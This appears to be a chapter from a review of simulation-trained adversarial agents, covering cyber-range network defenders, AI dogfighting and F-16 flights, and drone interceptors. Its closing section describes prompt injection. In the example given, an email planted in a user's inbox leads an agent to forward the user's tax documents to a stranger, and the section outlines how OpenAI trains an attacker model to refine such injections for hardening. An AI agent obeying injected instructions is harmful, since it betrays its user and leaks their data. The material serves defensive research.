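The experiment took place on Crate, the Swedish Defence Research Agency's cyber range (an emulated network for exercises and tests). The network imitated a maintenance organisation with a mail server, a payroll server and staff computers. Simulated users exchanged emails, opened files and visited internal websites. An automated attacker called Lore started on one machine and had two hours to take over others. In its "guided" configuration, Lore targeted only machines on the fastest route to the payroll server. The "exploratory" configuration chose targets more randomly, had more actions available and usually took over more machines.

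Every 30 seconds the defender received any new alerts and could power off one machine or block one machine's traffic to the rest of the network. It could not undo either action. Each machine had ratings from 1 to 5 for confidentiality, integrity and availability. According to the experiment's public data record, *Automated Cyber Attack & Defense Logs from ADS-24/Crate* (2026), the defender lost points equal to the sum of a machine's confidentiality and integrity ratings for each minute that the attacker controlled it. The defender lost the availability rating for each minute that the machine was off, and half that for each minute that its traffic was blocked. For a staff computer, the defender lost 7 points a minute if the attacker controlled it and 5 if it was off. A defender that shut down a clean staff computer at the start therefore lost 600 points by the end.

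The learned policies trained for 2 million steps in a simulator that varied the attacker's strategy, its starting point and the layout of the network. Like the graph-based agents in the previous section, they could handle added or missing machines without retraining. One policy trained with perfect alerts and the other with noisy alerts, where each possible attack step had a 1% chance of being falsely reported and a 1% chance of being missed. Nyberg and colleagues compared the two policies with a defender that did nothing and a simple rule that acted on every alert. They also recruited five people with log analysis experience, three of whom faced the guided attacker and two the exploratory one.

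The table gives mean scores, where zero is perfect.

| Defender | Guided attacker, no users | Guided attacker, users | Exploratory attacker, no users | Exploratory attacker, users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does nothing | −2,904 | −2,883 | −11,020 | −10,875 |
| Acts on every alert | −4,721 | −9,525 | −11,586 | −12,157 |
| Trained on clean alerts | −6,307 | −13,205 | −12,422 | −14,270 |
| Trained with 1% alert noise | −3,214 | −5,812 | −7,779 | −8,597 |
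| Human operators | – | −2,956 | – | −2,875 |

The policy trained on clean alerts performed worst in every column. With users present, it halved the damage from the guided attacker, from 2,883 points to 1,435, but its own actions incurred a penalty of 11,770 points, as much as switching off about 20 staff computers for the whole two hours. The noise-trained policy allowed slightly more damage, 1,655 points, but its actions incurred a penalty of 4,157.

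The noise-trained policy beat doing nothing against the exploratory attacker, by 2,278 points with users present. This lead is uncertain because each automated defender played about 30 of the 134 episodes, so each average in the table comes from perhaps seven or eight. The policy's scores had a standard deviation of 4,745, which implies a standard error of about 1,700. With the four conditions weighted equally, the policy lost an average of about 6,350 points, compared with 6,920 for doing nothing.

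The comparison also depends on how heavily an organisation weighs disruption against attack damage. With the guided attacker and users present, attack damage would have to count 3.4 times as much before the noise-trained policy beat doing nothing. For the human operators, 1.1 times would be enough. Against the exploratory attacker, the noise-trained policy would still beat doing nothing if attack damage counted for a quarter less.

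### Why false alerts cost so much

To measure false alerts, Nyberg and colleagues ran the network without an attacker or defender and counted every reported attack step as an error. On average, each possible step had a 1.7% chance of a false report in each time step without users, and 3.3% with them. These rates sound low, but two hours contain 240 time steps. If errors were independent and evenly spread, the chance of at least one false report of a given attack step would be

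1 − (1 − 0.033)²⁴⁰ = 99.97%.

Even at the 1% rate used in training, it would be 91%.

In a simulator with clean alerts, every alert comes from a real attack, so the best response is usually to act at once. A policy that learns this will keep shutting down healthy machines on a network where ordinary work sets off alerts. When training includes noise, needless shutdowns lower the policy's reward, so it learns to wait for more evidence. The noise-trained policy waited in 94% of its decisions, the clean-trained policy in 85% and the simple rule in 88%. The simple rule did better than the clean-trained policy because it acted only on machines with alerts of their own, while the policy also acted on machines when related ones had alerts.

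False alerts also helped the attacker. A defender could take only one action per time step, so responding to false alerts gave Lore more time to spread. Against the clean-trained policy, damage from the guided attacker rose from 816 to 1,435 points when users were present. Users made less difference with the exploratory attacker, probably because its scans of the staff computers set off alerts there anyway.

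An earlier simulation had produced more favourable results. In *Learning automated defense strategies using graph-based cyber attack simulations*, Nyberg and Johnson (2023) trained policies at different rates of false and missed alerts. Averaged over all the rates, the learned policies scored −50, compared with −73 for a rule like the one in the range experiment. But they tested each policy at the error rates it had trained on. They warned that performance would change with real alerts, and suggested testing policies at other noise levels to find the best level for training. The range experiment compared only two levels, zero and 1%, and the higher was below both measured rates. More noise in training might therefore help further. Imitating the pattern of real errors might also help, since a person at work can set off several related alerts at once.

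Some of the false alerts came from how the researchers translated the network's logs for the agents. The monitoring system had hundreds of rules for raising alerts, and the researchers matched these by hand to the attack steps in their model. They chose to include too many alerts rather than miss an attack, so most alerts they had observed counted as an attack step whatever their cause. The human operators worked from the monitoring system's own dashboard, where they could probably see more about each alert. This may explain part of their advantage. The operators lost only about 800 to 1,100 points on average through their defensive actions, although they let the guided attacker do more damage than the learned policies did.

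### Faults that the simulator left out

Nyberg and colleagues describe several other differences between the simulator and the range, some of them accidental. The machine where Lore started was mistakenly left without a monitoring program for the whole evaluation, and the defender could neither observe nor act on that machine. In the simulator a good defender could shut the attacker out completely, but on the range Lore could always continue scanning from its starting point. Another mistake prevented alerts for one type of attack step, connecting to other parts of the network.

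In early versions, blocking a machine's traffic also blocked its alerts, so the defender could no longer monitor any machine it isolated. Simulated users could turn machines on, as real staff can, and this undid the defender's shutdowns. The researchers fixed the blocking. They also stopped the simulated users from turning machines on, which made the range easier to defend but less realistic. Some commands also failed because a message queue was full, but the agents treated every action as successful.

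The most misleading fault was in the attacker, Lore, which did not work properly for several rounds. The researchers credited its poor results to their defenders, and discovered the problem only when the defender that did nothing scored very well. After that, they began every day with an undefended episode to check that Lore could still attack. Without this baseline, a developer could easily have published the broken rounds as a success.

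### The 66% success rate and a simulator built from logs

*FOE-Dreamer* (Du and Kiekintveld, 2026) argues for training defenders outside simulators, and cites a success rate of only 66% when policies moved from simulation to emulation. That figure is for attackers, and comes from *CybORG* (Standen, Lucas and colleagues, 2021), the original report on the CybORG simulator. The 2021 report left training defenders to future work.

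Standen and colleagues trained 21 attacking agents to take over a Windows server in a simulated network with three machines. They then ran each agent ten times on virtual machines, using a professional hacking tool, and 139 of the 210 runs succeeded. Almost half of the agents succeeded every time, while four never did. Excluding those four, the success rate was 82%. Occasional failures are normal because real exploits do not always work, but an agent that fails every time has probably learned something false. One agent left out a step needed to get round a firewall, probably because it relied on an artefact in the simulator's observations. This problem was not visible in its training score, since every agent had succeeded in the simulator.

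Another way to avoid such artefacts is to build the simulator from records of the emulated network. Li, El Rami and colleagues (2023), in *Enabling A Network AI Gym for Autonomous Cyber Agents*, logged 157,000 steps taken by attacking agents on a network of nine machines. Their program then counted what had happened after each action:

probability of a result = times the action led to that result in that situation / times the agent took the action in that situation.

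Training an attacker took 9 to 12 days on the emulated network, but 6 to 26 minutes in the generated simulator. After being moved back to the emulated network, all the trained agents carried out the best attack in more than 50 test episodes.

This is a much better result than CybORG's, but some of the logged steps came from agents training on the emulated network, so the simulator saves time mainly on later experiments. It also covers only the transitions recorded in the logs. The companion paper, *Unified Emulation-Simulation Training Environment for Autonomous Cyber Agents* (2023), identifies unseen transitions as a key problem when data are limited. Its training method switches between the simulator and the emulated network to fill the gaps. For a defender, the logs would also have to cover how attackers respond to its actions, and a new defence could change those responses, just as it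 could change where poachers set snares.

### Translating a policy from one simulator to another

A policy trained in one simulator normally cannot run in another, because each simulator describes the network and the available actions differently. In *Crossing the Cyber Divide*, Saika, Du and Piplai (2026) treat transfer between simulators as an easier version of the move to a real network. They trained an attacker in the simulator CyberWheel and ran it in another, NetSecGame, without further training.

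They first wrote a translator by hand. It describes each machine by how far the attack on it has progressed, from discovering the machine to stealing its data. The policy chooses which machine to attack further, and the translator turns this choice into an action that the simulator accepts.

The translated observations still differ statistically, for example because one simulator has more machines or reveals them faster. Saika and colleagues therefore added an encoder, a small neural network that converts observations from both simulators into a common form. A second network is trained to identify which simulator each encoded observation came from, and the encoder learns to prevent this. A third is trained to reconstruct the original observation, which keeps the encoder from discarding all the information. Information about the attacker's goal is not passed through the encoder, because aligning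 it across simulators made the goal harder to recognise.

| Method | Wins in CyberWheel | Wins in NetSecGame |
|---|---|---|
| No translation | 21.7% | 13.5% |
| Hand-written translation | 99.1% | 47.4% |
| Translation and encoder | 60.5% | 45.2% |

The encoder narrowed the gap in win rate between the two simulators from 51.7 percentage points to 15.3, but only because the win rate in CyberWheel fell by 38.6 points. The win rate in NetSecGame also fell slightly. Saika and colleagues see the smaller gap as evidence that the policy relies less on the peculiarities of the simulator it was trained in. That may be true, but the encoder did not help the policy attack NetSecGame, and a small sim-to-real gap is of little use if the policy performs poorly in both environments.

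The encoder was far more useful in a third simulator, CyberBattleSim, whose observations are less like CyberWheel's. The policy won all 20 games with the encoder, but did almost nothing and won none of its games with the hand-written translation alone. The same number could mean different things in the two simulators, so matching the format of the observations was not enough.

There is much less evidence about real software. Saika and colleagues compared the kinds of action that their transferred policies chose with those of a policy run on emulated machines. They measured the difference with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical, and found 0.087 for the translated CyberWheel policy and 0.111 for the untranslated one. But two attackers can use scans and exploits in the same proportions while only one of them chooses the right targets. The researchers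 leave full tests on emulated machines to future work.

### Learning in the network itself

Du and Kiekintveld avoid having to transfer the defender from a simulator by training it on the network it will protect. The "operational networks" in their title are emulated networks that run real software. The one they use has eight machines: two public web servers, a time server, a database server, an internal web server and three staff computers. Every five seconds, the defender can isolate or reboot a machine, monitor it more closely, set up a decoy or wait.

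The main difficulty is that the agents get too little experience. An episode lasts about eight minutes, and the researchers allowed three days of training on eight copies of the network. Even if resetting the machines took no time, that would allow only about 4,100 episodes, or 415,000 steps. The Swedish policies trained for 2 million simulated steps.

FOE-Dreamer gets more from each step by learning a world model, a neural network that predicts what will happen next. Training repeats four steps:

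1. The current policy plays one episode on each copy of the network, and the program stores the results.
2. The world model learns to predict the stored observations and rewards.
3. Starting from stored situations, the world model generates imaginary continuations in which the policy chooses the defender's actions.
4. The policy learns from these continuations, without touching the network.

The world model is a simulator, but the program keeps correcting it with new data from the network where the defender works. If alerts rise just after a user logs in and the defender isolates a machine, an ordinary model may attribute the increase to the wrong event. To separate these causes, FOE-Dreamer keeps one set of variables for things the defender can influence and another for the users' activity. The defender's last action feeds only into predictions of the first set.

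A separate neural network summarises the attacker's recent behaviour from the defender's observations and actions. This form of opponent modelling matters because the two scripted attackers call for different defences. The "avoidant" attacker leaves a machine at the first sign of a decoy, so a simple decoy may be enough to drive it away. The "enticed" attacker carries on if the target looks valuable, and the defender has to contain it.

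The table shows the average loss per episode after three days, over five training runs. Rainbow and IQN are standard reinforcement learning methods without a world model.

| Defender | Loss to avoidant attacker | Loss to enticed attacker |
|---|---|---|
| FOE-Dreamer | 48 | 38 |
| Without separate variables for users | 62 | 48 |
| Also without the attacker model | 78 | 58 |
| Rainbow | 102 | 76 |
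| IQN | 118 | 84 |
| Hand-written rules | 138 | 88 |
| Random actions | 152 | 242 |
| No action | 178 | 285 |

FOE-Dreamer roughly halved the loss compared with Rainbow. A plain world model achieved nearly half of that improvement (24 of the 54 points against the avoidant attacker and 18 of the 38 against the enticed one). The rest came from adding an attacker model and user variables. Their separate contributions are less clear because Du and Kiekintveld never tested the user variables without the attacker model.

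The researchers checked whether the variables had separated as intended. A linear formula using the user variables explained 72% to 79% of the variation in user activity, but one using the other variables explained only 14% to 18%. The separation cannot be complete, because isolating a machine also disconnects the people using it. The trained defender still made mistakes. It sometimes used both its decoys within the first 30 steps, leaving none for later. Before it had identified which attacker it faced, it sometimes kept isolating and rebooting machines, which disrupted users for no benefit.

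### Working out who the attacker is

During training, the program gave FOE-Dreamer's attacker model the attacker's actual actions so that it could learn to predict the attacker's next action and target. The finished defender does not need this information, but Rainbow and IQN never had it, so the comparison with them is not entirely fair. A defender learning from real intrusions would not have it either. Training on a working network therefore still requires a simulated attacker, and the attacker model learns that attacker's behaviour.

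The method in *Learning Red Agent Policy from Observations for Neurosymbolic Autonomous Cyber Agents* (Samaddar, Neema and colleagues, 2026) depends on similar labels. It works in the CAGE 2 simulator and infers the attacker's last action from the defender's action and the observations before and after it. It first learns a hidden variable that accounts for the changes the defender did not cause, then uses labelled examples to match this variable to named attacks. The paper reports high accuracy, even when the attacker switches between CAGE 2's two scripts during an episode. The method cannot name an attack that never appears in the labelled examples.

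Du and Kiekintveld tested FOE-Dreamer only against the two scripts it had trained on, neither of which learns. A real intruder might retreat from a few decoys on purpose so that the defender comes to rely on decoys, then ignore them on the way to the database. Unlike the capped poker program, FOE-Dreamer has no limit on how much it could lose to such deception, and calculating one would require a model of everything an intruder could do.

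*Optimal Security Response to Network Intrusions in IT Systems* (2025) objects more broadly to planning with a fixed model. Attackers and defenders both start with mistaken beliefs about the network and each other, so assuming that either has a perfect model is unrealistic. In *Automated Security Response through Online Learning with Adaptive Conjectures*, Hammar, Li and colleagues (2024) therefore propose a method in which the players keep learning during the game, even though their models of it are wrong.

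### Emulated ranges and real intruders

A range is good at exposing mistakes in how a simulator models machines. Hicks and colleagues consider accurate emulation of computers and networks feasible with widely available software, and the Swedish experiment exposed faults that further training in the simulator would not have revealed. Human users are harder to imitate than machines. In *PHASE*, Lamp, Hiser and colleagues (2025) trained a classifier on a university network's connection logs, and it distinguished devices that people were using from automated ones with over 90% accuracy. When they applied it to a widely used program for simulating office workers, they found consistent patterns that did not look human, and they used these findings to make the program more realistic.

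This matters for defenders because false alerts from users had a large effect in Sweden. If simulated users are more regular than real ones, a defender may distinguish them from an intruder too easily. The 3.3% rate is also specific to those users and that set of alert rules, so another organisation would have to measure its own.

Every Swedish episode contained an attack, but most two-hour periods on a real network do not. In a quiet period, shutting down machines in response to false alerts causes disruption with no benefit. The noise-trained policy saved 2,278 points when the exploratory attacker was present. If false alerts made it cause 3,000 points of disruption in a quiet two hours, it would be worth running only where such attacks occurred in more than 57% of two-hour periods. An organisation could instead switch the agent on after a person had confirmed an intrusion, but it would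 then lose some of the speed that makes automation attractive.

The attackers were also unusually familiar. Nyberg and colleagues chose which alerts to pass to their agents after running Lore on the network for a week, which probably made Lore easier to detect than an unknown intruder. Like CybORG's attackers, FOE-Dreamer's could choose only from a fixed list, with six kinds of action and four classes of vulnerability. A low loss against these attackers is little evidence of how a defender would perform against an intruder who uses a new exploit or studies the defender first.

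Ranges could provide better evidence on this. Crate already hosts national and international exercises, so researchers could ask skilled people to attack the trained defenders there. They could also train a new attacker against each finished defender, though the time this takes depends heavily on the range. The Swedish episodes started three hours apart, so an attacker that needed 10,000 episodes would take more than three years on a single copy of the network. On FOE-Dreamer's eight copies, with episodes of about eight minutes, the same training would take about a week, plus the time to reset the machines.

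## Fighter aircraft and interceptor drones trained in simulation

Programs that fly fighter aircraft do almost all their learning in simulators, because a mistake in a real aircraft can kill people. A network defence agent, by contrast, can practise on an emulated network, where recovering from a bad mistake takes little more than resetting some machines. Flight simulators have to imitate the enemy as well as the physics of flight, and engineers have much better ways of coping with errors in the physics than with errors in the simulated enemy.

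### The AlphaDogfight Trials

In August 2020 an AI program beat an experienced F-16 pilot in all five simulated dogfights. This was the final of DARPA's AlphaDogfight Trials, in which eight teams trained programs for close-range air combat. The organisers' paper, *AlphaDogfight Trials* (DeMay, White and colleagues, 2022), describes the practice opponents they supplied, which ranged from an aircraft flying straight and level to an agent trained by self-play. The winning program, Falco, built by a small company called Heron Systems, had fought billions of simulated dogfights against a league of 102 varied agents, a form of the population training described in the section on Go.

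The most important assumption was that each program always knew exactly where its opponent was. Pope, Ide and colleagues (2021), in *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Air Combat at DARPA's AlphaDogfight Trials*, describe the simulator from the point of view of Lockheed Martin's team, which came second. It supplied the opponent's position, velocity, orientation and remaining health without any sensor noise. There was no gun to fire. A program did damage by keeping its opponent inside a cone two degrees wide, between 500 and 3,000 feet in front of its nose. At a distance of d feet, the damage per second was

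(3,000 − d) / 2,500.

At 1,000 feet the cone reaches only about 17 feet to either side of its centre line. A program whose estimate of its opponent's position was off by 20 feet could therefore miss even if it aimed exactly at that estimate. The human pilot, call sign Banger, had a headset that displayed similar information, but a person can't use it to correct the aim ten times a second, as Falco did.

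Aviation Week's *DARPA*, a news report on the final, lists other simplifications. Banger did not experience the forces of hard turns. The simulator also left out the rules of air combat training, which forbid pilots from passing within 500 feet of each other or taking some head-on shots. Falco won largely through such shots. These rules would not apply in a real war, but Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Artificial Intelligence Easily Beats Human Fighter Pilot in DARPA Trial* reports that they had shaped Banger's habits, which Falco exploited.

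Lockheed Martin's program also won five out of five against a graduate of the Air Force's F-16 instructor course, which suggests that the conditions explain more of the result than any special quality of Falco. Five fights also gave Banger little time to look for weaknesses. In the last one, Banger tried fighting close to the minimum altitude. This was a good idea, because earlier versions of Heron's agents had flown below it in almost half of defensive situations, but the company had fixed this before the final.

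DARPA's programme manager was cautious about the win, remarking that "modeling and simulation is doomed to succeed" and worrying that the AI might have relied on a "weird digital artifact" (The Next Web, 2020).

### From the simulator to real jets

DARPA and the US Air Force then moved to the X-62A, an F-16 that engineers can program to handle like other aircraft. Pilots on board can switch off the AI. The table shows the main tests, including later ones on other F-16s.

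| Test | Opponent | Reported result |
|---|---|---|
| X-62A, December 2022 | Simulated aircraft | No major problems, but some differences from simulation |
| X-62A, September 2023 | F-16 with a human pilot | Safety pilots never had to take over |
| X-62A, reported February 2026 | Missile, presumably simulated | More than 100 test points flown |
| X-62A, April 2026 | T-38 jet with a human pilot | 27 intercepts in eight flights |
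| Other F-16s, reported July 2026 | None named | AI controlled the aircraft with a pilot on board |

All of these results come from officials or contractors, who have published very little data. DARPA's *ACE Program's AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* (2023) mentions that the first flights differed from simulation but does not say how. The flights also used simulated weapons.

The 2023 dogfights were the first between an AI and a person in real aircraft. The jets came within 2,000 feet of each other, presumably under agreed safety limits. Defense News reports that officials declined to say how often the AI won, because they had set out to show that such tests could be safe. *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning* (Kohler, 2024), an Air Force article, reports that the team changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software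 across 21 flights. At nearly 5,000 lines per flight, the team could revise its software quickly. The number doesn't measure the sim-to-real gap, though, because some changes may have added features or safety checks.

Lockheed Martin said the missile-evasion tests demonstrated "robust sim-to-real transfer", but The Aviationist's February 2026 report on them gives no success rate and no comparison between simulated and real flights.

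The April 2026 tests removed the assumption that had helped Falco most. D'Urso (2026) reports in *X-62 VISTA Conducts AI-Controlled Intercepts with IRST Pod* that the AI found its targets with a real infrared sensor on the aircraft. Lockheed Martin (2026) calls the intercepts successful, and AIN's *Lockheed Martin Demonstrates AI-Controlled Fighter Intercept* (2026) identifies the target as a piloted T-38 training jet. To judge the agent, readers would also need to know how many attempts it made and how hard the T-38's pilot tried to escape.

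In July 2026, DARPA announced that AI was flying F-16s from the ordinary fleet, fitted with a conversion kit that lets a pilot switch between human and AI control (DARPA, 2026). The announcement focuses on the kit and reports no combat results. The next programme will use these aircraft to test AI agents in combat beyond visual range, with several aircraft at once.

University research on air combat includes more data but is often tested only in simulation. In *Integrating Simulation and Machine Learning for Autonomous Aerial Combat Agents*, Dantas, Maximo and Yoneyama (2026) trained a pair of simulated F-16s to fight another pair at long range. Brazilian fighter pilots who watched recordings recognised tactics from their own training, such as mutual support. But the aircraft fought at a constant altitude, and their opponents followed fixed rules. The researchers warn that the policy may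 have overfitted to a predictable enemy, and they had no real flight data to check it against.

### Randomising the physics

Small drones are cheap and carry nobody, so researchers can fly riskier tests and publish the results. Many of these drones learn by domain randomisation. The developer chooses a range for each uncertain setting of the simulator. Typical settings are the drone's mass, its drag, the delay before a command takes effect and the noise in its sensors. Training then repeats three steps:

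1. Draw a value for each setting at random from its range.
2. Let the policy fly an episode in this version of the simulator, without telling it the values.
3. Adjust the policy to earn more reward, using episodes from many different versions.

In the notation of the first section, the policy maximises

the average of V(π, w′, o′) over worlds w′ drawn from P,

where P is the distribution of simulated worlds and o′ is the simulated opponent. Ordinary training is the special case in which P contains only one world. With a range of worlds, a policy earns little by relying on an exact mass or delay, because the next episode will have a different one. If the real drone lies somewhere inside the ranges, it is just another version to the policy.

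In *Reactive Aerobatic Flight via Reinforcement Learning*, Han, Huang and colleagues (2025) trained a policy to fly a drone upside down through a moving gate. They trained it in simulation on an idealised flight model with randomised settings, and it then flew a real drone without further training. The policy chooses the drone's total thrust and speed of rotation, and a conventional flight controller works out the motor speeds. They chose this division because having the policy set motor speeds directly tends to widen the gap between simulation and reality.

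### How wide the ranges should be

Developers can start by measuring the real aircraft several times and seeing how far the results disagree. Van Hamersveld, Smeur and Kriachko (2026), in *Autonomous fixed-wing interception using reinforcement learning*, did this for a small propeller aircraft with a 1.7-metre wingspan. Two measurement flights gave values for its basic drag that differed by 26%. They varied the simulated aircraft's settings by up to 30% around their best estimates, enough to cover this disagreement. But the two estimates of how the rudder affects sideways force had opposite signs, so a 30% range around either would exclude the other. The aircraft still flew well, so errors in that setting may not matter much.

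It is tempting to make every range very wide, but this produces timid policies. Take a drone that should turn as sharply as it can without stalling. Let 1 be the sharpest turn that a typical drone can sustain, and suppose that the simulated limit is equally likely to be anywhere from 1 − r to 1 + r. A turn of sharpness a earns a reward of a if it is within the limit, and nothing if the drone stalls. For a between 1 − r and 1 + r, the average reward is

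a × (1 + r − a) / (2r).

A gentler turn never stalls and simply earns a. The table shows the turn with the highest average reward for each range.

| Range of limits | Best turn | Chance of a stall | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exactly 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Within 10% | 0.9 | 0 | 0.9 |
| Within 30% | 0.7 | 0 | 0.7 |
| Within 50% | 0.75 | 25% | 0.56 |

If the real limit is 1, the policy trained on the 30% range gives up almost a third of the drone's ability to turn. With the 50% range, avoiding a stall in every version would require such gentle turns that the policy with the best average result stalls in a quarter of the versions. An average can hide these stalls. A maximin policy, which plans for the worst version, would turn at 0.5 and never stall, but it would give up even more turning ability on a typical drone.

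A policy can avoid some of this loss if it can infer from the aircraft's recent movements which version it is flying. Van Hamersveld and colleagues' policy receives three snapshots spread over one second, which might help it do so. The researchers still think the 30% range reduced performance. They took the figure from other research and are not sure their aircraft needed so much variation.

### An interceptor tested in flight

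The aircraft in this study is a prototype designed to ram or blow up hostile drones. A camera in its nose finds the target, a filter estimates the target's position and speed, and a neural network sets the throttle and control surfaces. The researchers trained the network in stages, starting with slow, nearby targets and later adding wind, noise and randomised physics.

The researchers found that the pattern of sensor errors mattered as well as the amount. When the error in each camera frame was independent of the errors in other frames, the filter removed them easily, which made the policy's task too simple. Real detectors can lose a target for seconds at a time, so they made the simulated detector fail in long bursts. In one later interception of a real aircraft, the policy succeeded even though the detector lost the target for at least 1.7 seconds.

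The policy had trained on 40 to 50 data updates a second, but in early test flights the aircraft supplied only 10 to 20. At 25 metres per second, the aircraft travels 2.5 metres between updates at 10 a second and half a metre at 50, and an interception meant coming within 3 metres of the target. The researchers changed the aircraft's software to match the simulator, which was simpler than training the policy to tolerate slow data. They also removed an input that measured the time since an engagement began, because it was always small in simulation but kept growing on the real aircraft, where the program ran continuously.

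| Target | Attempts | Counted as interceptions |
|---|---|---|
| Virtual, stationary | 6 | 5 |
| Virtual, moving at 8 metres per second | 8 | 4 |
| Real aircraft, manoeuvring | 6 | 3 |

Software simulated the targets and sent the real interceptor the positions they would have had in its camera image. The targets did not evade, and the simulated detections never dropped out. In two of the four failures against the moving target, the interceptor missed by 5.6 and 7.3 metres. In the other two it steered away, probably because the filter's position estimates were far outside the range seen in training.

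The real target followed a rectangular route while its pilot tried to evade. In the first attempt, the detector locked onto a bird or another aircraft, a kind of error the simulator did not include. The three successes are also less certain than the virtual ones, because both pilots took over at the last moment to prevent a collision and the target's flight log was corrupted. Video frames suggest distances of about 3.3, 6.0 and 8.1 metres, although the aircraft probably came closer just afterwards. It is unclear whether any of the three would meet the 3-metre standard used for the virtual targets.

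The researchers present the interceptor as a defence against Shahed-type attack drones, which can exceed 250 kilometres per hour, or about 69 metres per second. Their aircraft reaches about 40 metres per second, so it can test the training method but could not catch such a drone from behind.

After the flights, the researchers discovered a bug in their simulator that had made turning about twice as hard as in reality. The policy had worked anyway, which they reasonably take as a sign of its robustness, but they were lucky in the direction of the error. A policy trained on an aircraft that is harder to turn will probably manage one that turns more easily, while the opposite error could have taught it to start its turns too late.

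### Adding realism in steps

The virtual targets show the value of progressive fidelity, or making tests more realistic one step at a time. Early flights against a real target had failed, and the researchers couldn't tell whether the camera system or the flying was at fault. With a virtual target the detections were reliable, so any remaining failure had to have another cause. Once the aircraft could hit a stationary virtual target, the researchers made the target move, and only then returned to a real one.

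DARPA originally planned to move through similar steps, from simulation to small aircraft to full-sized ones. It skipped the small aircraft because the X-62A was available, and estimates that this saved a year or more. Skipping a step is less risky with safety pilots on board. For the missile-evasion tests, Lockheed Martin ran billions of missions in a very fast simulator, then moved to a more detailed F-16 simulator and finally to the X-62A.

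Flight data can also improve the simulator. A developer replays the recorded commands in the simulator, compares the predicted movement with the real movement, adjusts the simulator's settings until the two match, and trains the policy again. The Aviationist quotes Lockheed Martin's claim that its engineers did this between flights and could test updates within hours. If the new data are consistent, the developer can also narrow the ranges used for randomisation, which produces a less conservative policy.

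This corrects the simulator only for the kinds of flying in the records. A careful test pilot rarely stalls, so the records contain little data on stalls. Van Hamersveld and colleagues penalised steep angles during training instead of trying to model stalls, so that the policy would stay where they had reason to trust the simulator.

### Pursuers and evaders that learn together

In those simulations, the target was a moving point that did not react to the interceptor. In *Agile Interception of a Flying Target using Competitive Reinforcement Learning*, Gavin, Lacroix and Bronz (2026) trained both a drone that carries a net and a target drone of equal ability that tries to escape it. During training, each drone repeatedly found a way to beat the other, then lost its advantage when the other adapted.

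The table shows how often each pursuer caught each evader within ten seconds, in 10,000 simulated episodes per pairing. The rule-based evader moves away from the pursuer and the walls. Pure pursuit means flying straight at the target. Proportional navigation is a standard method for guiding missiles, adapted here for drones.

| Pursuer | Hovering evader | Rule-based evader | Learned evader |
|---|---|---|---|
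| Pure pursuit | 100% | 15.9% | 24.6% |
| Proportional navigation | 97.5% | 68.8% | 49.2% |
| Learned | 20.7% | 34.0% | 66.5% |

The learned pursuer was the best against the opponent it had trained with and by far the worst against a hovering drone, where it ran out of time in 74% of episodes. Gavin and colleagues suggest that it had rarely met a stationary evader and always acted as if its target would flee. It caught 90.7% of hovering drones in a smaller arena, where the evader had less room to move.

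Forgetting may have contributed, as the researchers warn that agents trained only against the latest version of their opponent tend to forget how to deal with earlier strategies. They did not measure this, but their training records show that both drones learned to hover before they learned to chase and escape. If the pursuer could catch hovering drones at that stage, it later lost the skill. Testing the pursuer against saved copies of earlier evaders would settle the question. The AlphaDogfight organisers kept such copies when training their own agents and chose practice opponents from among them.

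In the flight test, a real drone pursued a simulated evader for 28 seconds in an indoor arena and made seven catches. Cameras around the arena tracked the pursuer, and both drones had perfect information about each other, as in AlphaDogfight. The researchers did not randomise the physics. When the simulator predicted the pursuer's position a hundredth of a second ahead, the typical horizontal error was 9 millimetres. A drone flying at 7.5 metres per second, about the top speed in their simulated chases, covers 75 millimetres in that time. They report that their policies remain sensitive to errors in mass or motor limits, and recommend domain randomisation as a remedy.

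### The enemy as a setting

Randomising the enemy's speed, route and tactics, as Heron's league did in part, is better than training against a single opponent. But it trains the policy to do well on average, which is a sensible goal only for conditions that don't depend on the policy, such as air density. An enemy can choose its tactics to exploit the policy's weaknesses.

In Van Hamersveld and colleagues' simulations, wind of up to 9 metres per second hardly affected the interceptor's policy, but the direction of approach mattered much more. The policy, which had trained mainly on chases from behind, intercepted 83.3% of targets when it started behind them, 57.6% when it started head-on and 47.2% when it started at an angle of 45 degrees. If the three directions were equally common, it would intercept 62.7% of targets. However, a target that could see the interceptor coming might turn to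 make the angle 45 degrees, and the success rate would then fall to 47.2%.

The policy also did worse outside the range of speeds it had trained on. Simulated targets in training reached 12 metres per second along each axis. Against targets flying steadily at 20 metres per second, the policy succeeded in 70.2% of episodes and pure pursuit in 91.8%. Training on a wider range of speeds might fix this, but the same approach is harder to apply to decoys, feints and attacks on the sensor, because a simulator cannot randomise a tactic that its designers have not thought of.

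None of the published flight tests had an opponent who could study the AI over many fights and try anything to beat it. Air forces could arrange this with their own pilots, or train new simulated adversaries as researchers did with Go programs, but a foreign air force may have different aircraft, sensors and habits. Developers can correct a simulator's drag model with a few more flights, but correcting its model of an enemy would require records of that enemy fighting this particular AI. By the time developers had those records, the enemy would have learned from the same fights.

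## Language-model agents hardened with simulated attacks

A language-model agent is a language model that can use tools, such as a web browser or an email account, to carry out a person's requests. Attackers can study an agent from the day it is released, but its developer can correct it for every user at once. Developers mainly prepare for prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in text the agent will read, and the agent obeys them as if they came from its user. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) gives the example of a user who asks for a summary of unread emails. One email tells the agent to forward the user's tax documents to a stranger, and the agent does so.

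This is possible because the model receives the user's request and the emails together, as text. In *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections*, Shi, Lin and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) explain that current models do not perfectly distinguish instructions, which they should trust, from data, which they should not. They also found that models that follow instructions better are sometimes easier to attack, so general progress in AI doesn't automatically remove the weakness.

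Real attacks on a new product are few at first. When OpenAI released Atlas, a browser with a built-in agent, in October 2025, several people posted prompt injections that worked against it (Fortune, 2025), but a handful of demonstrations is far too little to train on. Coker (2026) noted in *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* that there had still been few incidents by August 2026, when the security organisation OWASP again ranked prompt injection as the greatest risk to language-model applications. Developers therefore generate attacks themselves.

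### An attacker that practises on a copy

OpenAI trained a language model to attack the Atlas agent. The process works like this:

1. The attacker proposes an injection, for example an email containing instructions for the agent.
2. A simulator shows how the agent would behave if it came across the injection during a task, and returns a full record of the agent's reasoning and actions.
3. The attacker uses this record to revise the injection, and repeats the simulation several times before settling on a final version.
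4. Reinforcement learning rewards the attacker when the final version succeeds.
5. OpenAI retrains the agent to ignore the injections and keep to the user's request, giving priority to attacks that still work.

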